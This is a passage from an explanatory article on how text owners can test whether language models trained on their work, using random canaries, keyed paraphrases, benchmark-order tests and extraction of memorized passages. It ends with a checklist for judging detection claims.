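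Some 128-character hashes stood out by more than ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, but 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a strong result. Wei and colleagues estimate that detection becomes reliable at about 90 occurrences, but they set the threshold at two standard deviations, which corresponds to a false positive rate of up to 5%. They also counted occurrences rather than documents, and two long hashes with many occurrences gave weak results because most of the copies were in the same document.

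Detection required far fewer copies in BLOOM than in CroissantLLM (90 versus 1,000), but BLOOM trained on about two tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,300 for CroissantLLM. Random characters may also be easier to detect than traps that resemble sentences. An owner therefore can't assume that either number of copies would apply to a new commercial model.

### Marks in the text itself

A string at the end of a page is easy to delete, so other methods change the text itself. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. This breaks familiar words into unusual tokens, which the model can learn. The strongest version chose a random pattern of replacements for each word in the vocabulary. Across 256 documents, it worked about as well as a random string of 20 characters.

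Readers can't see this mark, but a developer can remove it by converting the characters back. It also weakens when several owners use the same method, because the model then sees many of the possible spellings of each word. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, add that such characters interfere with search engines and can change how a model reads a test question.

Their own method publishes a paraphrase. A language model rewrites each document several times, and a secret key slightly influences its choice of words. At each position, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two lists, and the program makes words from one list a little more likely. The owner publishes the version written with one randomly chosen key and keeps the others. For each document, the test then computes

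d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

If the model trained on the published versions, d should be negative on average. Each document is compared only with paraphrases of itself, so differences in difficulty between documents mostly cancel out.

Rastogi and colleagues added four sets of test questions to 6.7 billion tokens of web text and continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the combined text. Each question appeared once. The table gives p-values, and its last column is a control using the original Pythia, which had not been trained on the questions.

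| Questions | Paraphrases with secret keys | Paraphrases without keys | Original Pythia, with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| ARC-C | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.38 |

The usual scores for single texts, including the loss and Min-K%, had AUCs of about 0.5 on the same questions. To check whether the model had merely learned to prefer the words favoured by the published key, Rastogi and colleagues used that key to paraphrase questions the model had not seen. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.73 across six kinds of text.

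These controls are encouraging, but the very small p-values depend on treating the documents as independent, not just on the random choice of a key. Each set of questions had a single published key, so if a model happens to assign higher probability to that key's words, the results for all the documents will shift in the same direction. This bias is probably small, because the favoured list changes with the preceding words. Choosing the published version separately for each document, which the method allows, would remove the problem. The experiment also used far less text than ordinary pretraining, so the signal may be weaker in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

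*LexiMark* (2025) also changes the wording. It replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms, and reports higher AUCs than earlier methods. This may strengthen the signal, but a fixed rule for choosing synonyms doesn't produce the equally likely alternatives that the rank bound needs. To produce them, an owner would have to choose at random among several suitable synonyms.

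*Perturb Your Data* (2025) marks a data set with specially selected paraphrases. Its test gave no false positives on models that had not trained on the marked text, with a cutoff of one in 10,000. Checking a few models can reveal a badly broken test but can't confirm a false positive rate that low.

All these methods require the owner to accept someone else's wording. This may be fine for exam questions or product descriptions, but few poets would agree to it.

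### The order of a data set

A benchmark's creators may have shuffled its questions before publishing the file, for reasons unrelated to detection, which made every order equally likely. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this randomness in a test that leaves the questions unchanged.

The tester joins the questions in their published order and computes the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. She then does the same for many random orders. A model that has not trained on the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability. If the published order has a higher probability than each of 999 random orders, the rank bound again gives a false positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000. Even ten questions provide enough orders for this test, with more than 3.6 million possible.

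Oren and colleagues reported that a more sensitive version of the test could detect a file of 1,000 examples in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model if the file appeared there a few times. They found little evidence of widespread contamination in the five public models they examined.

The test fails if the creators sorted the questions by topic, difficulty or date. A model could then prefer the published order because it makes sense, even if it never trained on the questions. The test can also miss contamination if the developer separated or reshuffled the questions before training on them. Rastogi and colleagues point out that a model must process large parts of the file together in its context window to learn the order. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the benchmark.

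### Long passages that the model reproduces

Extraction needs no random mark. The tester gives the model a prompt and checks whether it continues with a long passage from the disputed work. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence if a model that hadn't trained on the passage would almost never produce it. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly

FPR ≲ |P|/|U|

Here |P| is the number of prompts tried and |U| is the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion equally plausible continuations, the rate is about one in a million.

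Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, and they are never equally likely, so the formula is useful mainly for choosing passages and prompts. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is not evidence that it was trained on the sequence, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. Repeating a string from the prompt is not evidence of training either. Reproducing a 50-token passage of ordinary prose is much stronger evidence, because many other continuations are plausible.

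Small differences between a model's output and the source text don't weaken the evidence much. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) searched model outputs for copied passages of at least 161 characters. Allowing small differences raised the number of matches from 20,811 to 31,747. These were mostly British or American spellings, differences between editions, and missing words. When the researchers checked the least certain matches by hand, all of them were real copies.

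For a few books, extraction can recover much more than single passages. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a short prompt. But most of the models they tested had not memorized most of the books.

A developer can object that the model learned a passage from a review, a fan site or a collection of quotations. This objection is strong if the tester has found three famous sentences, but much weaker if the model reproduces obscure passages from every part of the book. The tester can also search the web for each passage beforehand and discard those that people often quote. The model may still have learned the passages from an illegal copy on another website, but then the developer still trained on the book.

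The other weakness is that extraction misses most training texts, so a model's failure to reproduce a text is almost no evidence that the text wasn't in its training data. Wei and colleagues expect extraction to work for a large newspaper whose articles appear all over the web, but not for most owners. Hayes and colleagues also found that how easily LiRA detected a text didn't predict whether the model would reproduce it.

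### If the text is already public

An owner who published without a marker can't add one to a copy that a developer has already collected. A trap in the next edition can only reveal training on that edition. She also can't use the paraphrasing method by comparing her original with new paraphrases instead of private versions. Rastogi and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts could distinguish human-written questions from paraphrases with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks. A model could therefore assign the original a higher probability for reasons unrelated to training on it.

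A writer's best option is to try to extract long, obscure passages from the model. This has a good chance of working mainly for works that exist in many copies online. The creators of a benchmark can use the order test if they shuffled the questions and can still prove they did.

Some owners may already have unplanned random markers. Pages often contain random article numbers, session codes or hashes, and BLOOM's results show that a model can memorize such strings. The owner has to know how the software generated them, since sequential numbers are useless here. If each string occurs only once, the owner will need thousands of them.

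None of these methods will work for most unmarked novels, articles and blog posts. Their owners need access to the training data, either through a court or from the developer.

### What developers could provide

A tool for searching the training data would help most directly. BLOOM's training collection has a public search tool, which Wei and colleagues used to count exact copies of their hashes, but they couldn't get the number of different documents that contained a hash. A good tool would also find near-copies and passages, and cover data from every stage of training. A developer that can't release its data could let an independent auditor run the searches.

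Search results are less reliable when the index is incomplete. Random canaries could help reveal gaps. If a publisher's identifier ranks first among 1,000 alternatives but the search tool doesn't find it, the index may be missing training data, and the developer should explain the discrepancy.

To measure how well membership tests work, developers could remove duplicates from their whole data collection and then set aside a random part of it, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Only about 3,000 held-out texts of each kind are needed to support a claim that a test's false positive rate is below 0.1%, if the test wrongly flags none of them. Developers would also have to keep these texts out of later training stages.

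If developers released saved checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, outsiders could form comparable groups of members and non-members without a held-out set, as some benchmarks already do. Developers could also plant canaries of different lengths, repeated different numbers of times, and publish how well each test detects them. Owners would then know how many copies of a trap they need for a test to detect it in that model.

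A held-out set gives only an average error rate, so for a dispute about a single text, searching the data is the better solution.

### Checks for a claimed detection

A reader who comes across a new test, or an accusation that relies on one, can ask the following questions:

1. **How did the testers choose the non-members?** Random assignment before training is best. Otherwise the two groups should match in source, date, length and quality, and any filter should apply to both. If the test relies on a planted string, the owner should be able to prove that she drew it at random and kept the alternatives secret.
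2. **How well does a blind classifier do?** Its AUC should be close to 0.5, with a sample large enough to reveal a difference as small as the claimed signal. The blind check that Meeus and colleagues ran on the copyright traps, for example, would be too imprecise to support an attack with an AUC of 0.55.
3. **How many members does the test catch at a low false positive rate?** The rate should suit the purpose. An auditor looking for leads may accept 5%, but an accusation needs a much lower rate, and the testers need enough non-members to measure it.
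4. **How uncertain is the result?** The report should give standard errors, repeat the test on retrained models where possible, and say how many scores, thresholds and models the testers tried. A control on a similar model that never trained on the texts is especially valuable.
5. **What counts as a member?** The claim may concern an exact text, a near-copy, a passage quoted elsewhere or a whole collection. A test that detects a collection of 10,000 articles can't show that any particular article was in it, and a test that detects a quotation can't show that the developer had the book.
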